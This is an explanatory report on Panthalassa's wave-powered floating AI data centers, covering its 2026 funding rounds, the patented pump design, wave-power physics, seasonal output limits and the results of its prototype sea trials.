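# Wave-Powered AI Data Centers at Sea and the $140 Million Bet on Panthalassa

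## The investment and the company behind it

Panthalassa, a company in Portland, Oregon, builds floating machines it calls nodes, which make electricity from ocean waves. The electricity stays on board, where it powers computers that run artificial intelligence models. Seawater cools the computers, and a satellite link carries the results to land. The nodes have no anchor or cable, and the company plans to station fleets of them hundreds of miles from any coast, where the waves are stronger and steadier.

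On 4 May 2026, Panthalassa announced $140 million in new financing to build wave-powered AI data centers at sea. Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, led the round. It was a Series B, which is usually a startup's second large sale of shares to outside investors. It was also one of the largest rounds any Portland startup has closed, according to Silicon Florist's *Quietly raising one of the largest rounds in Portland startup history* (2026).

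The new investors included John Doerr, a venture capitalist who backed Google and Amazon early, and TIME Ventures, the fund of Salesforce co-founder Marc Benioff. SciFi Ventures, which belongs to Max Levchin, who co-founded PayPal with Thiel, also invested, as did the venture funds of the Australian mining company Fortescue and the South Korean group Hanwha. Another new investor, the server maker Super Micro Computer, may have invested partly because Panthalassa could become a customer, since the nodes would carry the kind of hardware it sells. Five earlier backers put in more money, among them Lowercarbon Capital, Gigascale Capital and Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund. The company named 24 investors, including Thiel.

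Founders Fund first backed Panthalassa in 2018, but Thiel made the 2026 investment through his personal fund, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Peter Thiel is leading investment in an ocean data center* (Rogelberg, 2026). In 2008 he gave $500,000 to the Seasteading Institute, which promotes self-governing settlements on the high seas, the ocean beyond the zone of up to 200 nautical miles that each coastal country controls. According to Rogelberg, he no longer seems to expect such settlements soon. In the May announcement, he said demand for computing would outgrow what people can imagine.

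Panthalassa planned to use the money to finish a pilot factory near Portland and speed up the launch of Ocean-3, the first series of nodes meant to demonstrate AI computing at sea. The factory opened on 6 November in Vancouver, Washington, across the Columbia River from Portland. Ocean-3 was to enter the northern Pacific in 2026, with commercial nodes following in 2027. By 3 December the first Ocean-3 had reached its last stop before the open sea, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

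### From a wave to an answer

A node has a wide float at the surface and a long hollow tube hanging below it. Garth Sheldon-Coulson, the company's co-founder and chief executive, compares the shape to an upright lollipop in Latitude Media's *Are Thiel-funded floating data centers enough to make wave energy pencil* (2026). The node's bobbing forces seawater into a pressurized reservoir, and the water flows out through a turbine that drives a generator. The electricity powers graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. They sit in a sealed enclosure, and the surrounding seawater cools them. A customer's question reaches the GPUs through a low-Earth-orbit satellite, and the answer returns the same way. These satellites circle between a few hundred and about 2,000 kilometers up, close enough for a fast connection.

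The nodes are meant to run inference, which means using a finished model to answer requests. Training, the earlier step that sets the model's weights (the stored numbers that make up the model), takes far more communication between chips. A node needs the weights on board before it can answer anything, but after that it sends and receives little data. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about four characters of English, so a 2,000-character answer is about 500 tokens and takes up a few kilobytes.

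The business depends on text being easier to transmit than power. Bryson Robertson, who directs an energy research institute at the University of Victoria, told Latitude Media that undersea power cables cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a handful of miles. A cable to a generator in mid-ocean would be far too expensive. Each node instead uses its electricity to run AI models on board and sends out the resulting text through a small antenna.

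The Jerusalem Post reports an output of about 30 kilowatts for the Ocean-3 node and about 200 kilowatts for Ocean-4, its planned commercial successor. Latitude Media reports up to one megawatt (1,000 kilowatts) per node. Large data centers on land now draw hundreds of megawatts, and the biggest projects aim for a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). Matching one gigawatt would take 1,000 nodes at one megawatt each, or 5,000 at Ocean-4's planned output.

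That sum assumes that every node always runs at full power, which no weather-dependent generator does. Engineers describe the shortfall with the capacity factor, a machine's average output divided by its rated maximum. A one-megawatt node that averaged 400 kilowatts over a year would have a capacity factor of 40 percent, and a gigawatt of steady computing would then need 2,500 of them. The Jerusalem Post does not specify whether its figures of 30 and 200 kilowatts are averages or maximums, which makes a large difference to a buyer of computing.

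### Hydrogen, fuels and computing

Sheldon-Coulson and Brian Moffat incorporated the company in March 2016. Sheldon-Coulson had worked as an AI and energy researcher at the hedge fund Bridgewater, according to Energy Magazine (2026). By his account, they incorporated it the week Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and the founders concluded that the electricity grid would fall short by around 2030 if demand for computing kept growing exponentially. He told Latitude Media that they filed patents on wave-powered computer clusters at sea in 2017.

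For years, though, the company's public statements were about fuel. Panthalassa's *We're creating clean, cheap energy in the middle of the ocean*, a test version of its website that was still online in December 2025, gives the aim as turning wave energy into green hydrogen (hydrogen split from water with renewable electricity) and other clean fuels and delivering them around the world. That stated aim does not mention computing. By June 2025 Sheldon-Coulson was presenting both products. TBPN Digest's *Panthalassa is building ocean-based energy platforms to power distributed AI compute* (2025), a summary of an interview with him, lists AI computing first and synthetic fuels second. The funding announcement eleven months later did not mention fuels, but Panthalassa told Latitude Media in May that it was still looking at making synthetic fuels on the nodes for ships to collect.

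The 2017 patents show that the founders had thought of computing at sea, but not that the company meant to sell computing first, and its website suggests otherwise. The patents are better evidence than later accounts because their filing date can't change with the market. Both the usual story, that a hydrogen company discovered AI once the money arrived, and the founder's version, told ten years after the fact to reporters asking about AI, are too simple.

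Hydrogen and AI tokens are both ways to sell electricity generated far out at sea, which has no value until someone converts it into something that can be transported. Hydrogen requires a chemical plant on board and a ship to collect it, and then it has to compete with cheap fuel. Tokens need only a satellite link to reach customers, and in 2026 they had eager buyers.

Panthalassa is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside returns to shareholders. Its stated purpose is a sustainable future for the Earth through energy from the oceans. It had about 80 employees in mid-2025, according to TBPN Digest, and its website lists SpaceX, Blue Origin, Google and Apple among their former employers. The company tested its first prototype at sea in 2021, began building prototypes in Vancouver in 2022, and tested at sea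 again in 2024. It worked fairly quietly, and Sheldon-Coulson gave his first extended interview, to the journalist Ashlee Vance, only in April 2026, as Foundation for American Innovation's *Compute on the High Seas* (2026) noted at the time. The company announced the funding about two weeks later.

### Why investors looked offshore

The investors' case starts with the wait for electricity on land. Mike Schroepfer, the founder of Gigascale Capital and a former chief technology officer of Meta, told Latitude Media in a message that new data centers wait five to seven years for a grid connection. He has money in Panthalassa and therefore a reason to stress the delay, but people without a stake describe the same shortage. Rogelberg cites the energy analysts Wood Mackenzie, who found earlier in 2026 that limited growth in electricity capacity had slowed data center development in the United States.

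In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centers would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours (1 trillion kilowatt-hours) a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable (2026) reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The increase of roughly 500 terawatt-hours a year is an average of about 57 gigawatts. Supplying that would take about 57,000 nodes averaging a full megawatt each, or about 285,000 at Ocean-4's 200 kilowatts. Panthalassa will therefore not change the balance of supply and demand by 2030, but it only needs enough customers who cannot get power on land or would rather not wait for it.

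The other obstacle is opposition from communities near proposed data centers, which object to the power and water the facilities use. Many data centers shed heat by evaporating water, often from the same supply that serves a town. TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) connects the push offshore to these disputes. Oregon Public Broadcasting's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026) adds carbon emissions and disruption to neighborhoods as causes of the backlash. A data center in mid-ocean has no nearby residents and has ample cold water for cooling.

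Clay Dumas, another of the company's investors, told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks that The Jerusalem Post repeats, that growth would no longer depend on land, permits or a place in the queue for the grid. The question would be "Can we build a bigger factory?" This is the most attractive part of the pitch, since factories get faster and cheaper with practice and construction sites rarely do. But it leaves out component shortages. The International Energy Agency blamed the slow build-out on shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as well as on grid delays, and a node needs the same scarce chips and memory as a data center in Virginia. If chips are the tighter limit, a place to plug them in is worth less, and a buyer with few GPUs may prefer to keep them where a technician can reach them.

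A simpler objection is that the ocean may not be worth the trouble, at least in the short term, for countries with plenty of land for solar and wind power. Latitude Media gives the United States and Australia as examples, and points out that solar and wind are commercially proven and that developers increasingly pair them with storage. Michael Barnard, a climate technology consultant whom it quotes, adds that putting a data center inside a wave machine doesn't make wave energy any easier and leaves the operator with the engineering problems of both.

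Those problems have led many of the wave energy startups founded since the 1990s to close or move into other work. In 2025, AW-Energy in Finland filed for bankruptcy and AquaHarmonics in the United States ceased operations. Robertson thinks a lack of money was a large part of the reason. Most developers could afford only one or two prototypes, so a single failure at sea ended the company before it could learn from the failure and build another machine. He regards the Panthalassa round as the first to give a wave energy company the time to do that.

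The sums are new for wave energy. Oregon State University's wave energy test site near Newport, a major public facility, cost $80 million. Latitude Media cites an estimate of about $1 billion for the global wave energy market in 2025. Panthalassa has no commercial product, yet its valuation matches or exceeds that figure, which is odd even though market size and company valuation measure different things. Investors are plainly paying for a place in the AI business. Robertson calls this "using AI software money to do energy projects" and warns that anyone who expects results within months has mistaken energy infrastructure for software.

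### The money to date

Panthalassa had raised about $70 million before the Series B, according to *Panthalassa*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. The May round brought the total to about $210 million.

Panthalassa did not publish a valuation. The Financial Times, which Rogelberg cites, reported a figure close to $1 billion from a person familiar with the terms, and The Information later gave roughly $1 billion "after the investment". Such a valuation is the price of a new share multiplied by the total number of shares, and it includes the new cash. At $1 billion, the $140 million bought about 14 percent of the company, and the new investors valued the company before their investment at about $860 million. Some headlines confused the valuation with the amount raised. The title of TechRadar's *'We're now ready'* gives $1bn as the amount raised, but the article correctly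 reports a $140 million round and a valuation near $1 billion.

In August The Information reported, citing two people with direct knowledge of the deal, that Panthalassa was raising another $225 million at a valuation of nearly $2 billion, including the new investment. On 3 December Sheldon-Coulson announced a raise of $250 million. *Portland’s Panthalassa raises $250M more for wave powered data centers* (Turoczy, 2026) gives the valuation as nearly $2 billion, citing the Wall Street Journal.

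The $225 million and $250 million rounds are almost certainly the same one, which the company was negotiating in the summer and announced in the winter at a slightly larger size. Turoczy treats the December money as the outcome of the August search, though he does not say outright that the two are the same. The valuations are stronger evidence. If Panthalassa had closed a separate $225 million round in the summer, it would already have been worth nearly $2 billion. If it then sold another $250 million of shares and was still worth nearly $2 billion, investors would have cut the value of the existing business by about $250 million within a few months, even as it opened its factory. That can happen to a startup, but none of the reports mentions a cut.

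OPB's figures fit the single round as well. On 6 November, four weeks before the announcement, the broadcaster put the company's fundraising for the year at more than $300 million. The May round explains $140 million of that, so more than $160 million of the new money had probably arrived already. (OPB may instead have added the $225 million that the company was seeking to the $140 million it had, in which case its number is no independent check.)

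If the August report does not describe a separate round, Panthalassa has raised about $390 million in 2026 and about $460 million since its founding. Counting it as a separate round would then overstate the total since founding by nearly half, at $685 million.

Panthalassa's valuation rose faster than the evidence for its technology. Excluding the $250 million in new cash, the December round valued the existing company at about $1.75 billion, up from about $1 billion just after the May round. In those seven months Panthalassa opened its factory and brought the first Ocean-3 close to launch, but the pilot had not yet run an AI model in the open ocean when the investors agreed to pay.

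## How the node turns waves into electricity

Most of what is public about the inside of a node comes from patents. Sheldon-Coulson, Moffat and Place (2024), in *Inertial hydrodynamic pump and wave engine*, describe a floating pump that runs on the motion of waves. Sheldon-Coulson and Moffat founded Panthalassa, and the patent belongs to Lone Gull Holdings, which lists a Portland address. The European application, *Inertial hydrodynamic pump and wave engine* (2021), traces the invention to a filing in August 2018. Sheldon-Coulson dates the patents on floating computer clusters to 2017, so the founders apparently filed for the computers about a year before they filed for this way of powering them.

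A patent can cover designs its owners never built, because applicants write broadly to stop competitors from using a near copy. An American application published in March 2023, also titled *Inertial hydrodynamic pump and wave engine* (2023), covers floats that take up 2 to 10,000 square meters of sea. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* lists 86 patents for one inventor, evidently Moffat, including pumps that recirculate their water, a version that works with air and a wind-powered computing buoy. The US patent office granted a patent on one version of the pump in April 2023, again as *Inertial hydrodynamic pump and wave engine* (2023). All 22 of its claims require an electrolyzer, which splits water to make hydrogen, and computers appear only in the description. The electrolyzer requirement fits the company's earlier talk of fuels.

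The company's statements to reporters about Ocean-3 match the basic cycle in these documents. "On the inside, it works just like a hydroelectric dam," Sheldon-Coulson told the Wall Street Journal. The steel vessel is 170 feet long and 25 feet wide (52 by 7.6 meters), according to The Jerusalem Post. The finer details below, such as air pressures and the shape of the tube, come only from the patents, and Ocean-3 may differ.

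### One stroke of the pump

The tube below the float is open at the bottom and full of seawater. A tube 4 meters wide and 40 meters long, for example, would hold about 500 tonnes. The water has too much inertia to follow the float up and down, and the pump exploits this lag.

*Pressure-regulating hydrodynamic pump and wave engine* (2024), a later application from the same group, describes the cycle. As the float drops from the crest of a wave, the narrowing walls near the top of the tube push the water inside downward. The next wave lifts the float and tube, but the water's momentum keeps it sinking for a moment. The column inside the tube is now too low, so the pressure of the sea at the open lower end stops it and pushes it back up. By the time the column is rising fast, the float has passed the next crest and is coming down again. As the tube comes down over the rising water, some of the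 water shoots through the narrow neck into the float.

Water speeds up as it passes through the narrower neck. In an example from the March 2023 application, the upper mouth has about an eighth of the area of the bottom of the tube. In the ideal case, a column rising at 1.25 meters per second in the wide part would leave the neck at 10 meters per second, fast enough to climb about 5 meters. By comparison, the surface of a regular 3-meter, 10-second wave never rises faster than about 0.9 meters per second. A real tube does worse because of friction and because the neck stops part of the column.

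The jet lands in a reservoir, which can store energy in two ways. The float can hold the reservoir above sea level, as a dam does, or trapped air can press on the water. Compressed air also provides buoyancy, which saves material, but the inventors acknowledge that a hole in the wall of such a float could sink it. In the 2024 application, the air is typically at 120 to 200 kilopascals, compared with about 100 for the atmosphere. Each extra 10 kilopascals equals the pressure of about 1 meter of water, so the air provides the equivalent of 2 to 10 meters of "head", the height from which water would have to fall to deliver the same energy.

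The water then leaves through a pipe, where it spins a turbine that drives a generator. In the simplest version, these are the only moving parts. Waves also propel Ocean-3, which has no engine or propeller. The Jerusalem Post describes a cutout at the bottom of the hull that works as an underwater sail.

The pump loses some of the energy it captures. In the version patented in April 2023, hanging chains slow the jet so that the water settles in the reservoir, which dissipates the jet's remaining kinetic energy. The pump also loses energy if the water falls a long way from the neck to the reservoir, or if the reservoir is so full that water spills back down the tube.

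To limit those losses, the 2024 application adds a regulator with no compressor. When big waves fill the reservoir past a set level, water overflows into a pipe with a narrow throat. The fast flow there sucks in outside air and carries it down as bubbles into the air pocket. The higher pressure pushes the column in the tube further down, so fewer waves throw water into the reservoir, but each cubic meter that arrives delivers more energy to the turbine. When the sea calms and the reservoir drops, air escapes, the column rises closer to the neck, and smaller waves can fill the reservoir. In theory, this would eliminate the compressor, which would be hard to repair in mid-ocean.

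### Why the tube reaches so deep

The motion of a wave fades with depth. At a depth z, water moves exp(−2πz/λ) times as far as it does at the surface, where λ is the wavelength, the distance from one crest to the next. In deep water a 10-second wave is about 156 meters long, so water moves about 37 percent as far at a depth of 25 meters as at the surface, and about 13 percent as far at 50 meters.

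The pump needs a tube long enough to reach calm water. If the tube ended 5 meters down, the sea would push the water inside it up and down almost in step with the float, and little of it would reach the neck. Because the tube ends in calmer water, the column of water inside stays behind while the float moves. The column gives the float something to push against, as the seabed does for a moored machine.

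The water column's length also determines how quickly it swings up and down. A column of length L, open to the sea below, has a natural period of about 2π√(L/g), where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared. The period is about 10 seconds for a 25-meter column and 14 seconds for a 50-meter one. The column swings furthest when the waves arrive at about its own period, and typical ocean waves have periods of 10 to 15 seconds, according to the 2024 application. The narrow neck and the springy air above the column both shorten the natural period, so a real tube has to be somewhat longer than the formula suggests.

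Long swells require a deeper tube because their motion extends farther down. A 14-second swell is about 306 meters from crest to crest, and 50 meters down it still has 36 percent of its surface motion. That may be why the March 2023 application mentions tubes up to 175 meters deep, and why Latitude Media's *Building inference data centers on the high seas* describes nodes 85 meters long, much longer than Ocean-3. A single tube still works best over one range of wave periods, and the sea usually contains many. The inventors suggest fitting several tubes of different lengths to one float, but this would add steel and complexity to a machine whose main attraction is its simplicity.

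### What a wave can deliver

In deep water, waves carry about 0.49 × Hs² × Te kilowatts per meter of wave front. Hs is the significant wave height in meters, the average trough-to-crest height of the highest third of the waves. Te is the energy period in seconds, an average wave period weighted by energy. Waves twice as high with the same period carry four times the power.

A sea with a significant wave height of 3 meters and an energy period of 10 seconds carries about 44 kilowatts per meter of wave front (0.49 × 3² × 10). To produce the 30 kilowatts that The Jerusalem Post gives for Ocean-3, a node would have to turn all the power in 0.7 meters of wave front into electricity. That length, which engineers call the capture width, is only about 9 percent of Ocean-3's own width.

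According to the engineering magazine Machine Design, a point absorber can draw energy from a wider stretch of wave than it touches. Point absorbers are floats much smaller than a wavelength that take in waves from every direction. They absorb energy by making their own waves, which cancel part of the passing waves. A round float that only bobs up and down sends out rings, and the way these overlap with the straight crests of the passing waves limits its capture width to λ/2π, where λ is the wavelength. For 10-second waves, the limit is about 25 meters, regardless of the float's size.

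The table applies the two formulas to four sea states and to the outputs reported for the nodes. It simplifies by treating the energy period as the period of a regular wave.

| Height and period | Power per meter | Capture width for 30 kW | Capture width for 200 kW | Capture width for 1 MW | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m, 8 s | 3.9 kW | 7.7 m | 51 m | 255 m | 16 m |
| 2 m, 8 s | 16 kW | 1.9 m | 13 m | 64 m | 16 m |
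| 3 m, 10 s | 44 kW | 0.7 m | 4.5 m | 23 m | 25 m |
| 4 m, 11 s | 86 kW | 0.3 m | 2.3 m | 12 m | 30 m |

Ocean-3's output of 30 kilowatts is very plausible in most of these seas. In the 3-meter sea, it is less than 3 percent of the theoretical maximum. The 200 kilowatts planned for Ocean-4 is also plausible in that sea, at about 18 percent of the maximum, but in the 2-meter sea it would be about 80 percent. No real float captures that much in a mixed sea, because it would have to move in exactly the right rhythm for every wave at once. A small float would also have to move up and down much farther than the waves do.

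TBPN Digest gives a range of 200 kilowatts to 1 megawatt per node. Producing a megawatt in the 3-meter sea would require a capture width of 23 meters, close to the physical limit of 25, so the top figure can only be a maximum for rough weather. In a 6-meter, 13-second sea, the waves carry about 230 kilowatts per meter, and a megawatt requires a capture width of only 4.4 meters. Some calculations about replacing gigawatt data centers assume that a fleet averages a full megawatt per node, which would require nearly constant storm conditions.

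### How much water, and how long it lasts

The turbine's power output in watts is P = ηρgQh, where η is the combined efficiency of the turbine and generator, ρ is the density of seawater (about 1,025 kilograms per cubic meter), g is gravitational acceleration, Q is the flow in cubic meters per second, and h is the head in meters.

The 2024 application gives an example air pressure of 150 kilopascals, which produces a head of about 5 meters if the water in the reservoir is level with the sea outside. At an assumed efficiency of 80 percent, generating 30 kilowatts takes 0.75 cubic meters of water per second, or 7.5 cubic meters from each 10-second wave. The same output would take nearly 1.9 cubic meters per second with 2 meters of head, and less than 0.4 with 10 meters. Ocean-4's 200 kilowatts would take about 5 cubic meters per second at 5 meters of head. As in any low dam, these flows are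 large for the power they produce, which is much of the reason the machine is so big.

The neck delivers water in bursts, so the node has to smooth the flow before it reaches the turbine. Each burst also compresses the air pocket. In the 2024 application, a nominal pressure of 150 kilopascals may swing between 120 and 180, which would wear out the turbine's blades and bearings sooner if the swings reached it. The inventors therefore put a chamber between the turbine and the sea, with its own air space connected to the main pocket. When air pressure over the reservoir rises, it rises equally on the turbine's outlet side, so the pressure difference across the turbine doesn't change. The chamber drains through a small opening, so when the float bobs deeper, the chamber's water level takes many seconds to respond, and by then the float is usually rising again.

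The reservoir keeps the turbine running between bursts and can carry it through a run of small waves, but not much longer. With 5 meters of head, a cubic meter of water yields about 40 kilojoules, which runs a 30-kilowatt node for 1.3 seconds. A sphere as wide as Ocean-3 would hold about 230 cubic meters. Half full, it would run the node for about two and a half minutes, and in practice less, since the head falls as the water drains. Even if the entire vessel were a single tank, it would empty in under an hour. Running the node at 30 kilowatts through a calm day would take about 64,000 cubic meters of water, enough to fill about 25 Olympic swimming pools.

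For longer lulls, the node needs batteries or has to do less computing. The March 2023 application covers both options. It mentions storage for 10 to 20 seconds, to even out the electricity, and enough to run every computer on board for a day without waves. A day at Ocean-4's 200 kilowatts is 4.8 megawatt-hours, about what a large container-sized grid battery holds. A ship-sized float could carry that much storage, but the batteries would add weight and cost, and they would lose capacity as they aged.

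The cheaper option is to match the computers' power use to the waves. The inventors describe shutting computers down a few at a time as power falls, or slowing their clocks, and choosing jobs to fit the forecast. Patent Leaderboard lists a separate patent from February 2024, "Reservoir-regulating digital load control". When the chips draw more current, the generator becomes harder to turn and the water leaves more slowly, so the computers can brake the turbine and help control the reservoir's level. This suits work that can wait much better than work for customers who expect an answer within seconds. Chips also still cost money when they sit idle in a calm sea.

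### Power around the clock

Panthalassa says its nodes generate clean electricity around the clock, in a press release quoted in Ukrainian in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект на воді. У Тихому океані розгорнуть мережу плавучих дата-центрів* (2026). Sheldon-Coulson makes the same claim in an article on GeoGarage (2026), comparing waves to a battery that stores the sun's energy for a node to use day and night.

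Sunlight heats the air unevenly and causes wind, and wind blowing over long stretches of water builds waves that travel for days after the wind drops. Wave power therefore doesn't stop at night as solar power does. It also changes more slowly than wind power and is easier to forecast. *How Much Wave Energy Is in Our Oceans*, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, calls wave power predictable, which would help an operator decide which computing jobs to accept for the next day. But the article also reports that existing data sets on wave energy may be less reliable than researchers had thought, so a developer can't simply estimate a node's future income from a map.

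The main difficulty is that waves are much weaker in summer. Long-running buoys off Oregon and Washington record average significant wave heights of roughly 3.5 to 4 meters in midwinter and a little under 2 meters in July and August. Summer waves also have shorter periods. Winter seas therefore carry around five times as much power, about the difference between the bottom row and the 2-meter row of the table. Waves in the calmest weeks are smaller than these averages. In a 1-meter, 8-second sea, Ocean-3 would need a capture width equal to its full width to sustain 30 kilowatts.

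As waves weaken, the node's output may fall faster than wave power does, because water that doesn't reach the top of the neck adds nothing to the reservoir. The inventors acknowledge in the patent granted in April 2023 that in mild waves the water might not rise high enough and generation could stop. Their remedy is to take on ballast so that the float sits lower, presents a wider section to the waves and absorbs more of their energy. But this also lowers the reservoir, so each cubic meter of water does less work in the turbine.

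Suppose a node can just reach 200 kilowatts in the 3-meter sea and has the same capture width, 4.5 meters, in the 2-meter sea. In the 2-meter sea it would produce about 70 kilowatts, roughly a third as much, before any loss from waves that fall short of the neck. A node with a smaller generator would have steadier output. With a 30-kilowatt generator and a capture width of 1.9 meters, it could in principle run at full power through an average summer day, but it would leave most of the available winter energy unused.

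Every wave developer faces this choice between more power and steadier power. *Maybe Less Is More* (Coe, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) warns against favoring the sites with the highest average power, because intermittency and capacity factor may also affect the economics. The case for a small generator is stronger for a floating data center than for a power plant, since expensive chips earn the most when they run all the time. The company's two planned machines differ in how they balance output and steadiness, and it can promise 30 kilowatts around the clock much more safely than 200.

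Unlike moored machines, nodes can move, and the patents describe vessels that seek out better waves. That should help them avoid a local calm, but following winter across the equator would be harder. The trip from 45 degrees north to 45 degrees south is about 10,000 kilometers and would take nearly four months each way at an assumed speed of 2 knots. It would be simpler to station part of the fleet in the Southern Ocean, where the waves stay high all year.

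### Other ways to catch a wave

Engineers have tried many ways to turn the slow, powerful motion of waves into electricity. Hinged machines such as the Pelamis, a chain of long cylinders that floats on the surface, bend at the joints as waves pass. Rams at the joints pump oil through hydraulic motors, which turn generators. High-pressure oil carries a lot of energy in a small volume. At 150 times atmospheric pressure and 80 percent efficiency, generating 30 kilowatts takes about 2.5 liters of oil per second, where the node would need 750 liters of seawater. The drawback is that the joints, seals and hoses flex with every wave, more than 3 million times a year if waves arrive 10 seconds apart.

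Direct-drive machines don't use the oil. In a typical one, the float pulls a row of magnets past a set of coils to generate electricity, with few steps at which to lose energy. But waves move slowly, and generators work best at high speed. In a 3-meter, 10-second wave, the surface moves at an average of 0.6 meters per second, so a machine producing 30 kilowatts has to resist with an average force of about 50 kilonewtons, the weight of a 5-tonne load. That requires a big, heavy generator. Its output also drops to zero twice in every wave, when the float stops at the top and bottom, so computers would need batteries or capacitors to bridge each gap. The float also needs something to pull against, usually a mooring on the seabed or a second large body underwater.

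Panthalassa's pump avoids most of these problems. Its turbine spins in one direction at a fairly steady speed, and the column of water in the tube takes the place of a mooring. It has fewer parts that can break than a hinged machine and smaller electrical peaks than a direct-drive one. But it wastes energy in splashing, stops in small waves and needs a very large hull for its output.

The node most closely resembles an oscillating water column, a chamber in which waves push water up and down and the water drives air through a turbine. Earlier devices also pumped the water itself. *SeaDog Wave Pump*, an entry in OpenEI's public database of energy devices, describes a float that works a piston and sends seawater at high pressure to a turbine or a desalination plant. *Wave-driven water pump has no moving parts* (Gordon, 2011) describes how the inventor Gangolf Jobb modified an oscillating water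 column to lift water directly and tried a small prototype at the North Sea. Jobb wanted to drain lowlands with rows of pumps along the coast. Panthalassa hangs its pump from a free-floating hull, stores the water under pressure and uses the power where it is generated. The node can therefore operate far from the coast, but that distance makes a machine the length of a 15-story building hard to reach.

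## What has been tested at sea, and what the sea does to machines

Panthalassa's longest sea trial of known length lasted three weeks. According to TBPN Digest, the company wants each node to work for three to five years before it returns to shore. No node is known to have spent a full winter in the open ocean, so the evidence for that lifetime comes from short trials, tests on land and the record of other companies' machines.

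### The prototypes

Panthalassa launched Ocean-1 from Port Angeles, Washington, in 2021 and followed it with the larger Ocean-2 in early 2024. The Daily Herald's *That mysterious floating object near Everett?* (2024) places both trials in the Strait of Juan de Fuca, which links Puget Sound to the Pacific. Ocean-2 was 200 feet (61 meters) long and about 30 feet across at the top, and it lay on its side under tow. On 13 February, Sheldon-Coulson told the newspaper that the buoy had just returned from three weeks of trials and that a barge would take it to Portland.

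PRIMRE's *Ocean-2 Puget Sound Trial*, an entry in a US Department of Energy database, lists power generation and satellite communication among other things Panthalassa tested. The entry dates the trial to February, but it lasted three weeks and ended by February 13, so it must have begun in January. The entry classifies the site as a constricted channel and gives no figure for power output.

Sheldon-Coulson told Latitude Media that both prototypes deployed in the North Pacific off Oregon and Washington, but the strait is more sheltered than that description suggests. Pacific swell enters at the western end, but land shelters the channel on both sides, and the waves are usually much smaller than on the open coast. A 4-meter, 11-second sea carries about 22 times as much power as a 1-meter, 8-second one. Even poor output in the strait would therefore reveal little about what the machine could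 produce offshore, and surviving in the strait would reveal little about whether it could survive offshore.

Very little is public about the third prototype, Wavehopper. Panthalassa named it in the May funding announcement but gave no location, trial length or output. The company says the three prototypes proved power generation, propulsion, autonomy and computing at sea. Latitude Media reported in an article that Ocean-1 and Ocean-2 carried no data center components, but Sheldon-Coulson said on the outlet's podcast that the prototypes had proved both computing and hydrogen production in trials lasting weeks. Both accounts can be true if Wavehopper did the computing, or if the computers were too small to count as a data center. Sheldon-Coulson describes the Ocean-3 series as the company's first to run inference at sea.

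The biggest gap is the power output. Wave energy developers normally summarize performance in a power matrix, a table of average output for each combination of wave height and period. With that table and a few years of wave records, a customer can estimate what a machine would generate at any site. Panthalassa has not published a power matrix for any prototype, nor the total energy each produced or the wave conditions during its tests. TechRadar's *The ocean is really unlimited* credits the company with proving that waves can power a floating platform. That is probably right, but only the company and perhaps its investors know how much power the prototypes produced, and in what seas.

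Sheldon-Coulson's performance figures come from simulations. He told Latitude Media that engineers run virtual nodes through 11 years of historical ocean data, and that the best designs, with two to four hours of battery storage, give the computers full power between 99 and 99.8 percent of the time. That would mean 18 to 88 hours a year at less than full power. The engineers model how the node responds to the ocean conditions, and the company can check that model only against measurements at sea.

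### Ocean-3 and the nodes after it

Ocean-3 had not sailed by 4 December. Haberler's *Panthalassa'nın dalga enerjili yüzen veri merkezi Ocean 3 Pasifik'e açılacak* (2026), a report from Turkey's Anadolu Agency, describes it as preparing to enter the Pacific after final checks. In May, Sheldon-Coulson expected the first machine of the series, Ocean-3.1, to start in October, and 3.2 and 3.3 to join it by the spring or summer of 2027. A delay of a month or two is not unusual for a new vessel, but it has moved the launch into the stormiest part of the year.

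| Machine | Sea trial | Length | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-1 | Strait of Juan de Fuca, 2021 | Smaller than Ocean-2 | Not published |
| Ocean-2 | Strait of Juan de Fuca, three weeks in early 2024 | 200 ft (61 m) | Not published |
| Wavehopper | 2024, place not published | Not published | Not published |
| Ocean-3 | Awaiting launch | 170 ft (52 m) | About 30 kW expected |
| Ocean-4 | Planned for 2027 | Not published | About 200 kW expected |
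| Southern Hemisphere nodes | Planned from early 2028 | Probably about 278 ft (85 m) | 400 kW likely, up to 1 MW |

Ocean-3 is shorter than Ocean-2 and only about 60 percent as long as the 278-foot node that TechSpot and others describe. The difference seems to depend on where the machines will operate. Sheldon-Coulson calls the prototypes full scale for the North Pacific and plans larger nodes, up to 30 meters across, for the Southern Hemisphere. The 278-foot node is almost certainly one of these larger nodes. Because they come after Ocean-4, this also explains why he gives early 2028 for "full scale" systems when the company promises commercial deployments in 2027.

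Sheldon-Coulson claims a capacity factor above 90 percent for optimized nodes in southern seas, where he says waves average 4 to 4.5 meters and rarely fall below 3. Summer waves off Oregon are well below that. If Ocean-4 did achieve 90 percent, it would average at least 180 kilowatts, and it would hardly matter whether the reported 200 is an average or a peak. Until the company publishes a year of measurements, a buyer would do well to treat both the 30 and the 200 kilowatts as maximums.

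### Longer trials by other companies

Other developers have kept machines at sea for much longer. The Scottish company Mocean Energy ran one for 13 months, until the spring of 2024, and TechSpot reports that it generated electricity in waves as high as 40 feet (12 meters). It produced about 10 kilowatts, and less in small seas. Mocean now wants to build floating data centers too, with each node supplying 500 kilowatts from waves and sunlight, 50 times as much as the trial machine. *Mocean Energy raises £5m to put AI data centres out to sea* (Young, 2026) gives 2028 for the pilot and 2030 for full deployment. The company's ambitions seem to have grown quickly. In July it was aiming for up to 6 gigawatts by 2040, and by November it was aiming for 10 gigawatts within a decade.

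Mocean has shown that a small machine can last, and Panthalassa has built a large one but run it only briefly. Neither result shows that a large machine can last, because the loads on a structure change with its size. A hull twice as long, wide and thick weighs eight times as much, and long hulls bend in ways that short ones do not.

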